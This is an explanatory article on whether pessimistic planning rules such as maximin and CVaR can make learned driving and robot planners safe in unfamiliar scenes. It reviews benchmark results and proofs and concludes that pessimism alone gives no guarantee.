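# Can pessimistic planning guarantee safety in situations a learned system was not trained for?

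## What is a pessimistic planner, and what would count as a guarantee?

A pessimistic planner is a program that chooses actions for a machine, such as a car or a robot arm, by comparing how badly each possible plan might turn out and picking the plan whose bad case is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule in 1939 for decisions in which nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the outcomes. Decision theorists call it maximin, because it maximises the minimum. Roboticists adopted it because learned systems tend to work well in situations like those in their training data but can fail badly in others, with no visible drop in confidence. Whether pessimism can protect against such failures depends on what the planner is pessimistic about, and whether anyone can prove that it does depends also on what counts as proof.

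### Learned planners and unfamiliar scenes

A basic learned planner fits a model of the machine's dynamics to recorded data, then searches for the actions that look best according to that model (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The fitted model is called a *world model*. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a conditional probability, in shortened notation $P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$. Given the current state $s$ and an action $a$, the model returns probabilities for the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ and the reward $r$; $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system of this type. Ten times a second, it scores 135 candidate sequences of steering, throttle and braking, each 1.6 seconds long, searches again around the best of them, and carries out the first action of the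 resulting sequence.

Some planners have no world model and instead score a plan by how likely an expert driver would have been to drive it. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) presents one such method, robust imitative planning. Planners with and without a world model both search for the plan that does best on a learned score, which is the feature that matters here.

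The textbook recipe requires data that cover enough of the possible states and actions. *Coverage* means how well the training data represent the situations and actions that a given policy would meet, where a policy is any rule that maps situations to actions. The *training distribution* is the process that produced the data, including how often it produced rain, roundabouts or cyclists. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) scene* is a situation that this process would produce rarely or never. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found no generally agreed definition of the term and described two views. The first compares the distributions that generate the training and test data. The second takes a particular model and identifies the region in which its predictions can be trusted. The definition above includes rare situations partly because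 of the second view, since a model can predict badly on uncommon inputs even when nothing about the world has changed.

What the planner lacks in such a scene is knowledge, and the term for that is *epistemic uncertainty*. It differs from randomness in the world. Whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb is partly chance, and more data will not settle it. How a car brakes on wet cobbles, when all the data come from dry asphalt, is something more data would settle. The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is an *ensemble*: engineers train several networks separately on the same task and measure how far their answers spread. On familiar inputs the data pull all the networks towards the same answer. On unfamiliar ones nothing forces them to agree. Filos and colleagues used the variance $u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k[\log q_k(y \mid x)]$, where $q_k(y \mid x)$ is network $k$'s probability that an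 expert facing scene $x$ would drive plan $y$. (That networks can disagree when they are wrong does not mean that they always will.)

### Why the top-scoring plan is suspect

Suppose a model's errors are perfectly fair: for any plan fixed in advance, it overrates as much as it underrates. A planner that maximises the model's score will still, on average, overrate the plan it picks. Qu and colleagues give a short proof. Write $J(a)$ for the model's score of plan $a$, $J^*(a)$ for the true score, and $e(a) = J(a) - J^*(a)$ for the error. Let $\hat a$ be the plan with the highest model score and $a^*$ the plan that is really best. Since $J(\hat a) \ge J(a^*)$, rearranging gives

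$$e(\hat a) - e(a^*) \;\ge\; J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The plan $a^*$ does not depend on the model, so its error averages to zero over the randomness in training. The expected error of the chosen plan is therefore at least as large as the expected loss from choosing it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. For example, if the model misjudges each of two equally good plans by plus or minus 5 points, independently and with equal chance, the chosen plan's score is too high by 2.5 points on average. With ten such plans, it is too high by almost 5.

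In practice, the model's errors are larger where data are sparse, so the chosen plan tends to come from there. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives an example from a simulated robot arm. The world model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it, so the planner produced grasps that missed. A better search would only have found such plans faster. Running the planner, recording its failures and retraining the model on them raised the score with one world model from 66.6 to 84.8 percent on the harder goals.

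*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if some policy $\pi$ scores higher than another policy $\pi'$ under the model but lower in reality. If the planner may use any policy, including ones that change over time, such a reversal exists between any two non-trivial models that do not order all policies identically. The result establishes only that a reversed pair exists; the two policies might differ very slightly, and a given planner might never encounter them. The paper also shows that exploitation is avoidable if small reversals are tolerated and the planner looks only a limited distance ahead.

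*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a more encouraging result that is consistent with this. On a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing upright, the model's predicted returns were close to the returns the planner actually got, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper gives a short horizon and replanning at every step as the likely reasons. However, this was a single simple task that the model had trained on.

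### Two ways to end up somewhere unfamiliar

*Self-induced shift* occurs when a system's own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations, which it could avoid by acting as in the training data. For example, suppose a network learns to drive by copying an expert who always keeps to the middle of the lane. If it makes a small steering error and the car drifts towards the kerb, the network's input is now a view that appears nowhere in its data, so its next error is likely to be bigger.

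Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that if the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, its expected number of errors over $T$ steps of its own driving can reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$, rather than the hoped-for $T\epsilon$. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy that makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. At an error rate of one in ten thousand, $T\epsilon$ for a minute of driving is 0.12 errors and $T^2\epsilon$ is 144. The larger figure is an upper bound that some problems do reach, but Kieto's policy drove alone on simulated roads for hours without a collision.

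*External shift* happens when the world changes so that every available action is untested. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models under this kind of shift in the CARLA simulator. It pairs ordinary routes with altered ones that keep the same location and traffic but add one novelty, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian, or trucks and hay bales that block the whole road. Across seven learned driving models, the share of successful routes was on average 22.8 percent lower on the altered routes than on the ordinary ones. A rule-based driver, extended to handle the new scenarios and given access to the simulator's internal state, still succeeded on 95.3 percent of the altered routes, so most of them were solvable. In the harshest scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest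 learned models fell from near-perfect scores to zero, and one planned a path into the picture.

The difference matters for pessimism because under self-induced shift a familiar plan is usually available, and a planner that penalizes unfamiliar plans will find it. In front of the printed wall, no plan is familiar. The training data include braking, but not braking for a printed wall, so the planner has to rank plans by guessing their outcomes.

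### Scoring rules, from hopeful to gloomy

Suppose the planner has a *model set*, a collection of $K$ models that it treats as possible, and model $k$ gives plan $y$ the score $q_k(y)$. Some rule must turn the $K$ scores into one number. A small example, patterned on a diagram in Filos and colleagues, shows how much hangs on the choice. A car comes upon an unfamiliar obstruction and has three options. Three models estimate the chance of no collision:

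| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Swerve | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Slow down | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Five common rules give these results, where $m(y)$ and $v(y)$ are the mean and variance of a plan's three scores:

| Rule | Formula | Fast | Swerve | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | $\max_k q_k(y)$ | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | Fast |
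| Average | $m(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k q_k(y)$ | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.833 | Swerve |
| Mean minus variance | $m(y) - \beta\, v(y)$, with $\beta = 1$ | 0.516 | 0.811 | 0.833 | Slow |
| Conditional value at risk | mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of scores, with $\alpha = 2/3$ | 0.54 | 0.775 | 0.825 | Slow |
| Worst case (maximin) | $\min_k q_k(y)$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Slow |

A *pessimistic objective*, such as those at the lower end of this table, ranks plans by their worst or near-worst score over the model set. The best-case rule picks a plan that has a 90% chance of a crash under one model. Averaging avoids that plan but ranks swerving above slowing down by less than 0.01, and the order depends on the type of average. Filos and colleagues average the logarithms of the scores, which ranks plans in the same order as a geometric mean and penalizes a single low score more heavily than an ordinary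 average does. With the scores above, the geometric mean is 0.821 for swerving and 0.833 for slowing down, so this rule chooses slowing down.

Of the intermediate rules, conditional value at risk (CVaR) has the better pedigree. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define it for a random cost $Z$, where high is bad. They start from the value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P[Z > z] \le \alpha\}$, the level that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. CVaR is the average of this quantity over the whole bad tail:

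$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)\, d\tau.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the plain average, and shrinking $\alpha$ towards zero approaches the worst case. Their costs vary because outcomes are random, while the scores in the example vary because models disagree, but the arithmetic is the same.

Majumdar and Pavone also show how the mean-variance rule can go wrong. Suppose one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely conditions, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second is worse in one condition and never better. Yet mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum chooses the second. The rule penalises the first controller because its low cost of 1 increases the variance. CVaR cannot produce this error. CVaR also equals the worst expected cost over a certain set of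 probability distributions. In the three-model example, averaging the worst two thirds of the scores is equivalent to letting an opponent choose the models' weights, with no weight above one half.

Full pessimism can make a planner too cautious to be useful. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car judging every trip by its worst conceivable outcome "would never leave the garage". A fully pessimistic choice also depends on the lowest score from any model in the set, so one badly fitted network that gives every sensible plan a low score can determine which plan is chosen. Filos and colleagues therefore suggest CVaR as a less pessimistic substitute.

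### Four things "guaranteed safe" could mean

From here on, a *guarantee* means a proved bound on unsafe events that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) notes that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety virtually unattainable for autonomous systems without restrictive assumptions. Bounds also differ in what they guarantee.

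The strongest guarantee is that a safety constraint holds in every case. Brunke and colleagues write this hard constraint as $c(x_t, u_t, w_t) \le 0$ at all times $t$, for state $x_t$, action $u_t$ and disturbance $w_t$. The quantity $c$ is positive when something unsafe happens, such as the distance by which a car has crossed the lane marking. Proving that the constraint always holds typically requires a known limit on the size of the disturbance.

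A weaker guarantee is safety with high probability in each case, $P(c \le 0) \ge p$. Conformal prediction, which sets error margins from past errors, aims to provide this kind of guarantee. Its strength depends on what counts as a case. If the bound applies to single decisions and $p$ is 0.999, a car that makes 1,200 decisions a minute has only about a 30 percent chance of getting through a minute without a failure, assuming the failures are independent. A bound per trip is far more useful to a passenger.

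Third, the guarantee may cover an average. Brunke and colleagues write this as $E[\sum_t c_t] \le d$, which caps the expected total of unsafe cost over a run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is not equivalent to capping the probability of a collision during an episode. A car that touches something once in every ten trips and a car that has ten contacts in one trip out of a hundred both average 0.1 contacts per trip, but the first is ten times as likely to have a contact on a given trip. Other guarantees average over the whole course of learning. In a no-regret result, of the kind Ross and colleagues use, the learner's average loss over $N$ rounds exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Such a result can hold despite any fixed number of early crashes.

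The last kind of guarantee is relative to another policy. For the copying driver, Ross and colleagues state the bound $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$, where $J$ is now total cost, $\pi$ the copy and $\pi^*$ the expert. This bound can be very useful if the expert is good, but if the expert would also have hit the printed wall, the learner could hit it too and still satisfy the bound.

### Preferring safe plans and refusing unsafe ones

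All the scoring rules above are *objectives*. They rank plans, and the planner takes the top one however low its score. A *constraint* instead rejects every plan whose safety score falls below a threshold, and the planner optimises something else, such as progress, among the rest. In the three-plan example, the worst-case objective always returns "slow down". A constraint requiring a worst-case score of at least 0.5 would also admit swerving, and a planner optimising progress might choose it. A threshold of 0.75 would leave only slowing down, and a threshold of 0.9 would rule out all three plans.

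SAFER's objective lets its planner accept a risk of collision in exchange for a higher return. The planner maximises predicted return minus $50\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the predicted probability that a collision has already happened, averaged over the 1.6-second horizon. Qu and colleagues chose the weight so that the penalty for a certain, immediate collision is about as large as the entire return of a good plan. A plan with $\bar\rho = 0.1$ loses only 5 points, so the planner still prefers it to a plan with $\bar\rho = 0$ if its predicted return is more than 5 points higher. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety in this soft way, whose main attraction is that it needs no explicit model of the machine or its surroundings.

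A constraint looks more like a guarantee than an objective does, and it can be part of one if the score is trustworthy. If the score is learned, the constraint applies a threshold to predictions, which may be wrong in the unfamiliar scenes where the constraint is needed. A constraint can also reject every plan, whereas a planner with only an objective can still pick the best plan available. The car keeps moving even when no plan passes, and as Sinha and colleagues observe, a robot must always choose some action. A constraint therefore needs a *fallback*, a simpler action such as braking to a stop, and the fallback has to be safe in the same unfamiliar scene where the planner found no acceptable plan.

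## How much did pessimism reduce hazards in unfamiliar driving scenes?

Robust imitative planning (RIP), which Filos and colleagues published in 2020, optimizes an objective and has no constraint that could reject a plan. Later planners outperform it, but its experiments are still informative about pessimism. Filos and colleagues compared a worst-case rule, an average, a best-case rule and a single model, using networks they had trained in the same way, so differences between the results should come from the rule or from chance.

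### How RIP scores a plan

RIP extends the *deep imitative model*, which Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine presented in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018). This is a network that takes in a description $x$ of the scene, such as a laser scan and the car's last few positions, and gives a probability density to every path the car might follow next. A path $y = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ is a list of future positions, and the network builds up its density one position at a time:

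$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(s_t;\ \mu(y_{<t}, x),\ \Sigma(y_{<t}, x)\big).$$

Given the scene and the positions so far, the network predicts a bell curve for the next position, with centre $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$. Each curve has one peak, but the distribution over whole paths can have several. At a junction, for example, a small early lean to the left moves all the later curves to the left. Training adjusts the network to give the paths that expert drivers took as high a density as possible. It requires no reward function and no examples of crashes.

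To direct the car to its destination, a navigation system supplies a goal $G$, and the planner adds a term $\log p(G \mid y)$, where $p(G \mid y)$ falls off like a bell curve as the end of path $y$ gets farther from the goal. A deep imitative model picks the path with the highest value of $\log q(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y)$, and a conventional controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

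Filos and colleagues replaced the single network with an ensemble. Each of the $K$ networks starts from its own random weights and trains on its own resampled copy of the data, in which some scenes appear several times and others not at all. The planner then maximises

$$\bigoplus_{k} \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y),$$

where $\bigoplus$ stands for the worst-case, averaging or best-case rule. Keeping only $q_1$ gives back the deep imitative model.

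The averaging version is fairly pessimistic because it averages logarithms. If two of three networks give a path a density of 1 and the third gives it one millionth, the ordinary average is 0.67, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a density of 0.01. A very low density from one network is therefore nearly enough to rule a path out, which may help explain why averaging and the worst case perform alike.

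The planner searches for the best path by starting from a guess and repeatedly shifting the positions to raise the combined score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 typical expert paths. This was 20 times faster and didn't hurt performance in familiar scenes, but it performed noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones.

### Asking an expert when the networks disagree

The ensemble also provides a warning signal, the variance $u(y)$ of the networks' log scores for a path. To test it, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that had led to a crash and looked at the signal four seconds before impact. They found the variance useful for detecting the coming crashes, but not the single model's log-likelihood.

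Their adaptive variant, AdaRIP, acts on this signal. It plans as RIP does, then computes $u(y^*)$ for the chosen path $y^*$. If $u(y^*)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system gets a path from an expert, follows it instead of $y^*$, stores it, and updates the networks on the stored examples. The designers set $\tau$ on validation data so that the detector misses a chosen fraction of dangerous cases.

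On the tasks where RIP had done worst, AdaRIP's success rate rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations. The expert was CARLA's rule-based autopilot, which, unlike a distracted human, can take over instantly. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and tends to forget old skills as it learns new ones. AdaRIP also helps only if the variance crosses the threshold before the car is in trouble, which may not happen because networks trained on the same data can agree on a bad plan.

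### Off-road plans on recorded scenes

Tigas, Filos and colleagues (2019) reported the earliest measurements in a workshop paper, *Robust Imitative Planning*. They recorded 80,000 scenes of the autopilot driving in Town 1 of the CARLA simulator and trained on 80 percent of them. They tested on held-out scenes from Town 1, on Towns 2 to 5, whose street layouts differ, and on roundabouts, which Town 1 does not have. They counted a planned path as a hazard if it left the road on the simulator's map of the scene.

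The planner proposed a path for each recorded scene, and the researchers checked it against the map without having a car drive it. A bad plan in one scene could not lead to a worse view in the next, so the test excludes self-induced shift. It also does not count collisions. The planner's goal in each scene was the point the autopilot had actually reached, which made the task easier.

On roundabouts, about 68 percent of the single model's plans left the road, compared with about 32 percent under either the worst-case rule or averaging. The best-case rule uses the same ensemble, but about 66 percent of its plans still left the road, so having several networks helped only when a low score from one of them counted against a path.

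Averaging did better than the worst-case rule in the five towns. On held-out scenes from Town 1, for example, the off-road share was 10.6 percent for the single model, 9.1 percent for the worst-case rule and 5.3 percent for averaging. Averaging roughly halved the hazards in four of the towns, while the worst-case rule reduced them by 5 to 20 percent. The ± values in the paper's results table repeat the means, so there is no usable estimate of sampling error. The large gap on roundabouts is unlikely to be noise, but the smaller gaps are harder to judge.

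Even with pessimism, almost a third of the roundabout plans went off the road, perhaps partly because of the search method. To plan in real time, Tigas and colleagues had the planner choose only from a library of 128 path shapes taken from the autopilot's driving in Town 1, which has no roundabouts.

### CARNOVEL: driving through the unfamiliar scene

In the 2020 paper, Filos and colleagues put the planners in control of the car and tested them on CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built from CARLA scenes that differ from the training town: turns that are not right angles, a busy town, hills and roundabouts. They built it because the existing CARLA Challenge let systems train on the same scenarios it tested. The deep imitative model and another learned driver scored almost perfectly on the Challenge but succeeded in 20 and 8 percent of runs, respectively, on CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

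Every planner trained on autopilot demonstrations from Town 1. Each planner then drove every start-and-destination pair ten times, with the simulator's initial state randomised. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an infraction (a traffic violation or an accident). The table gives success rates, with infractions per kilometre in brackets.

| Task | Runs | Single model | Best case | Averaging | Worst case |
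|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 74% (5.56) | 69% (7.93) | 84% (7.86) | 87% (4.91) |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% (8.47) | 51% (3.74) | 65% (5.86) | 63% (3.17) |
| Hills | 40 | 70% (6.87) | 75% (5.49) | 97.5% (0.26) | 87.5% (1.83) |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% (6.19) | 6% (6.78) | 38% (5.48) | 42% (4.32) |

The paper uses inconsistent units for its infraction figures. The table's heading multiplies them by one thousandth, while the text gives 0.26 infractions per kilometre on hills. The text must be right, because the worst-case planner's 70 runs on abnormal turns averaged 102 metres, or about 7 kilometres in total. A single infraction over that distance gives a rate of 0.14 per kilometre, so the 0.00491 implied by the table's heading is impossible.

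Over all four tasks, the single model succeeded in about 142 of 270 runs, the best-case rule in 137, averaging in 188 and the worst case in 186. So pessimism in the broad sense, which includes the average of logarithms, removed about a third of the single model's failures. The average and the true worst case performed about equally well on this measure. Averaging succeeded in four more runs on hills and two more in the busy town, and the worst case in two more each on turns and roundabouts.

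Full pessimism, the worst-case rule, appears to reduce infractions. It had the lowest rate in three of the four tasks and a lower rate than the single model in all four. Averaging did not always improve on the single model. On abnormal turns it completed more runs but committed 41 percent more infractions per kilometre, so the runs that failed must have failed badly. However, the standard errors are very large. For abnormal turns they are 5.70 for averaging and 3.60 for the worst-case rule, while the two rates differ by only 2.95. Trials this small leave wide confidence limits in any case.

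Filos and colleagues also tested how well the rules predicted real driving recorded in Boston. On average, the single model's path was 3.64 metres from the human driver's, compared with 3.39 for the averaging rule and 3.29 for the worst-case rule. They note that they could not control how far the test scenes differed from the training scenes, so this result is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

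"Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?" claims only that RIP can recover from "some" distribution shifts, and it introduces AdaRIP because pessimism was not always enough. At roundabouts, the best version of RIP still failed in 58 percent of runs.

### A likeness to experts is not a measure of safety

RIP's worst-case rule picks a path that no network rates as very untypical of an expert. Its score does not include any estimate of danger, unlike the scores in the earlier three-plan example, which were chances of avoiding a collision.

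This kind of planner guards against uncertainty about what experts would do, and only indirectly against crashes. In many scenes, dangerous plans are also untypical of experts. Experts stay on the road, for example, which probably explains why the method cut off-road plans so sharply. But safety sometimes requires something experts rarely do. If a lorry lies across a fast road, and the demonstrations contain thousands of clips of cars holding their speed on such roads but none of a car stopping dead, every network may give a low density to an emergency stop. The worst-case rule would then penalise stopping, and so would the goal term, because the goal lies beyond the lorry.

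### Later tests of RIP

An independent rerun by Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, gave much less favourable results. They compared RIP with the single deep imitative model in the same software framework, on 100 navigation tasks in Town 1 and 100 in Town 2, with three trials per task. They counted two kinds of failure, collisions with another car and "inertia", in which the car sits almost still for at least 15 seconds before time runs out.

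| Planner | Town 1: all failures | inertia | collision | Town 2: all failures | inertia | collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 65% | 40% | 25% | 74% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 77% | 42% | 35% | 83% | 43% | 40% |
| Single model's path at constant speed | 71% | 0% | 71% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| Causal speed model | 20% | 6% | 14% | 38% | 7% | 31% |

RIP did worse than the single model in both towns, including the one it had trained in. It also failed more often than a car that followed the single model's path at constant speed. In Town 2 it stalled more and collided slightly less, as one would expect from excessive caution. But in Town 1 collisions rose from 25 to 35 percent while stalling hardly changed, and one would not expect this from excessive caution.

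These tasks demanded interaction with traffic, whereas much of CARNOVEL tests unusual road shapes, so the two sets of results can both be right. Samsami and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they do not say which of RIP's combining rules they used. Their planner kept the imitative model for the path but used a small network to choose the speed from two inputs, both related to the car in front. It cut failures to 20 percent in Town 1 without any pessimism, which suggests that the imitative models had learned the wrong cues for when to stop and go. An ensemble of networks that had all learned the same wrong cues would show little disagreement.

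RIP's lead on its own benchmark did not last either. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that a planner without a worst-case rule succeeded in 80 percent of CARNOVEL roundabout runs, against 42 percent for RIP. The planner also reached 100 percent on hills and did better than RIP in the busy town (76 percent against 63), but slightly worse on abnormal turns (83 percent against 87). It committed far fewer infractions per kilometre than RIP on abnormal turns (1.49 against 4.91) but more in the busy town (5.51 against 3.17). RIP's figures, including the standard errors, match those of 2020, so they appear to be copied, which would make this a comparison between two separate experiments.

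The newer planner proposes several goals, converts each into a path using a model of how the car moves, and ranks the paths. It describes positions relative to the road, as a distance along it and an offset from its centre line. A roundabout looks much like any other road in those coordinates, which may be why the gain there was so large. If so, knowledge of road geometry raised the success rate more than caution had, by making an unfamiliar scene familiar.

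### When the worst case is the wrong case

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) provides the clearest recent comparison of scoring rules. The uncertainty it addresses is how other road users will move. A network trained on about 160,000 recorded scenes generates possible movements for them, a rule-based planner proposes plans for the car, and a hand-written cost function scores every plan against every predicted movement. The pessimistic planner takes its worst case over movements sampled from one model, whereas RIP takes it over several models. The cost function also includes collisions, which RIP's score does not.

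The tests ran in the nuPlan simulator, where the car drove itself while a pedestrian or another driver broke the rules. Scores range from 0 to 100 and drop to zero if the car is at fault in a collision, leaves the drivable area or fails to make progress. The pedestrian columns below cover scenes without other traffic. The last column also covers scenes with several vehicles and scenes in which a driver jumps a red light.

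| Scoring rule | Pedestrian runs across | Pedestrian walks across | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.5 |
| Conditional value at risk | 68.3 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 79.4 |
| Mixture of normal and hostile predictions | 74.2 | 100.0 | 86.6 |

The worst-case planner is by far the best when the pedestrian runs, because it slows down for a dash that the other rules treat as unlikely. When the pedestrian walks, slowing down causes accidents, because the car arrives just as the pedestrian steps in front of it and has too little room to stop. The car should instead speed up slightly and pass before the pedestrian reaches the lane. Over all the scenarios, full pessimism did no better than planning with the expected cost.

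Zhao and Soatto's own method steers the prediction network towards movements that would lead to a collision with the car, then averages the cost over eight of these hostile predictions and two normal ones. It scored 87.1 in the single-pedestrian scenes, compared with 62.1 for hostile predictions alone and 79.6 for normal predictions alone. Two normal predictions out of ten were enough to stop the planner from risking a likely accident to avoid an unlikely one. Despite its better average, the mixture did much worse than the worst-case rule against the running pedestrian, where caution was justified.

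A milder form of pessimism also appears in current end-to-end planners, which go from camera images to a path within one learned system. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, left an existing planner's perception and its 64 candidate paths unchanged and replaced only the part that ranks them. The new part imagines each candidate under four learned "future conditions", estimates ten quantiles of the outcome, and computes

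$$\hat J = \hat\mu - \lambda_{\text{tail}}\,(\hat\mu - \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}) - \lambda_{\text{var}}\,\hat\sigma.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the mean outcome, $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$ is the average of the two lowest quantiles, and $\hat\sigma$ is the spread across the four conditions. The two weights $\lambda$ set how much poor outcomes in the lowest quantiles and variation across conditions count against a path.

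With this change, the planner's score rose from 93.1 to 94.2 on the NAVSIM-v1 benchmark, where human drivers score 94.8, and from 48.3 to 51.3 on the harder NAVSIM-v2. On HUGSIM, where the planner controls the car throughout, it rose from 35.7 to 39.5. These gains are consistent but small, and the scores combine safety with qualities such as progress and comfort, so they do not measure how many accidents were avoided. The new ranking part also looks further ahead than the old one, so some of the improvement may come from that and not from the weight on bad outcomes.

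### Searching for bad futures

A planner that takes the worst case over a handful of sampled futures can easily miss a rare crash. If one future in a thousand ends in a crash, ten samples will include one about 1 percent of the time. Several recent planners therefore search for bad futures directly.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for bad outcomes using world models that generate video. Such a model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a video of what might follow an action. For a given scene and action, the starting noise completely determines the video, so changing the noise changes the predicted future. The user describes a bad outcome in words, such as "a collision occurs". A second network, which can interpret both video and text, scores whether the video shows that outcome, and the method adjusts the noise to raise the score.

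Without a constraint, this search would drift to unusual noise that produces impossible videos, so a second term keeps the noise statistically similar to the noise used in training. The planner then looks for the action $a$ whose worst plausible video is least bad, $\min_a \max_\epsilon C(f(\epsilon, a))$, where $f$ is the video model, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $C$ measures how bad the video is. On driving and robot-arm models, the evaluation detected 94 percent of dangerous outcomes, up from 54 percent. When Seo and colleagues used the method to improve a robot arm's policy, the policy's success rate rose from 39 to 71 percent.

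Limiting how an adversary can change a model's predictions matters at least as much as having it search for failures. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) shows this with a method called LUCID, which works on a world model's compressed internal description of the scene instead of on video. The adversary may alter the model's predicted next state to bring failure closer, but the altered prediction must stay within a set distance of the original, and the resulting state must resemble states in the training data.

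The first test of LUCID used a simulated toy car with random disturbances to its steering or position. The true worst case can be computed in this setting, so it was possible to check whether LUCID classified states correctly as safe or unsafe. With position disturbances, 21.8 percent of runs failed under a safety filter that used average predictions, 3.4 percent under one that used the worst of ten samples, and 2.1 percent under LUCID. The result depended heavily on how far the adversary could go. At half the calibrated distance, the filter classified 27 percent of unsafe states as safe, up from 7 percent. At double the distance, it classified 73 percent of safe states as unsafe, up from 2 percent.

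Seo and Bajcsy simulated a robot arm that had to slide one block onto another while friction and mass varied. One policy they tested succeeded in 44 percent of runs, failed in 54 percent and timed out in the rest. LUCID succeeded in 73 percent and failed in 19 percent. When they removed the requirement that imagined states resemble the training data, the adversary could make a block fall in physically impossible ways. No action looked safe, so the arm never finished the task. It still failed in 43 percent of runs, so the extra pessimism did little to improve safety.

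LUCID's safety filter lowered the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent when a real robot arm served a fried egg from a spatula. In a separate test of 20 trials per method, using LUCID to choose among the policy's proposed actions raised the policy's success rate from 35 to 70 percent.

These are larger improvements than RIP achieved, and the variations in friction are a real external disturbance. But the world model had trained on examples of the task that included failures, so it could partly predict how an egg slides off a spatula. Seo and Bajcsy note that the search cannot recover outcomes that the world model has never learned to represent. The printed wall in Gerstenecker and colleagues' driving tests is such a case. If every future the model can generate shows the road continuing, even the worst of them contains no wall.

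## Why can a pessimistic objective guarantee nothing by itself?

Better models would help with the printed wall, but the difficulty is more general. In an unfamiliar scene, several models that fit the training data equally well may predict different outcomes, and the planner cannot use a scoring rule to determine which prediction is true.

### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose a flood covers a two-lane road and has washed away one lane but left the other intact. A self-driving car must take either the left lane or the right. Its training data contain no floods, and its sensors register the same flat brown surface whichever lane is missing. The right lane is missing in world 1, and the left lane is missing in world 2.

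The planner receives the same information in both worlds, so it must choose the same way in both. Let $p$ be the probability that it takes the left lane. Its probability of crashing is $1-p$ in world 1 and $p$ in world 2. These add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. A planner that always goes left is certain to crash in world 2. A planner that tosses a coin crashes with probability one half in each world, and no planner has a better worst case.

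The scoring rule affects only the value of $p$, so the argument applies to both optimistic and pessimistic planners. If a pessimistic planner's model set contains both worlds, both lanes have a worst-case score of zero, so the rule cannot choose between them. If the set contains only models that resemble world 1, the left lane gets a perfect worst-case score, so the planner chooses it, and in world 2 the car drives into the hole.

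Letting the planner experiment does not help if it experiments only in familiar conditions. *ExpEvolve* (2026) proves this for an agent that tests programs in one environment and must then submit a program for another. Suppose two hypotheses predict identical results in the first environment, but the best program for the second depends on which hypothesis is true, and submitting the wrong program gives a loss of at least $\Delta$. Then the agent's expected loss is at least $\Delta/2$ under one of the hypotheses, however many trials it runs.

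A planner can still succeed most of the time without a guarantee. If the left lane survives 99 floods in 100, a car that goes left will crash in only 1 percent of them. But the 99-in-100 figure is a fact about floods that the planner's training data did not supply.

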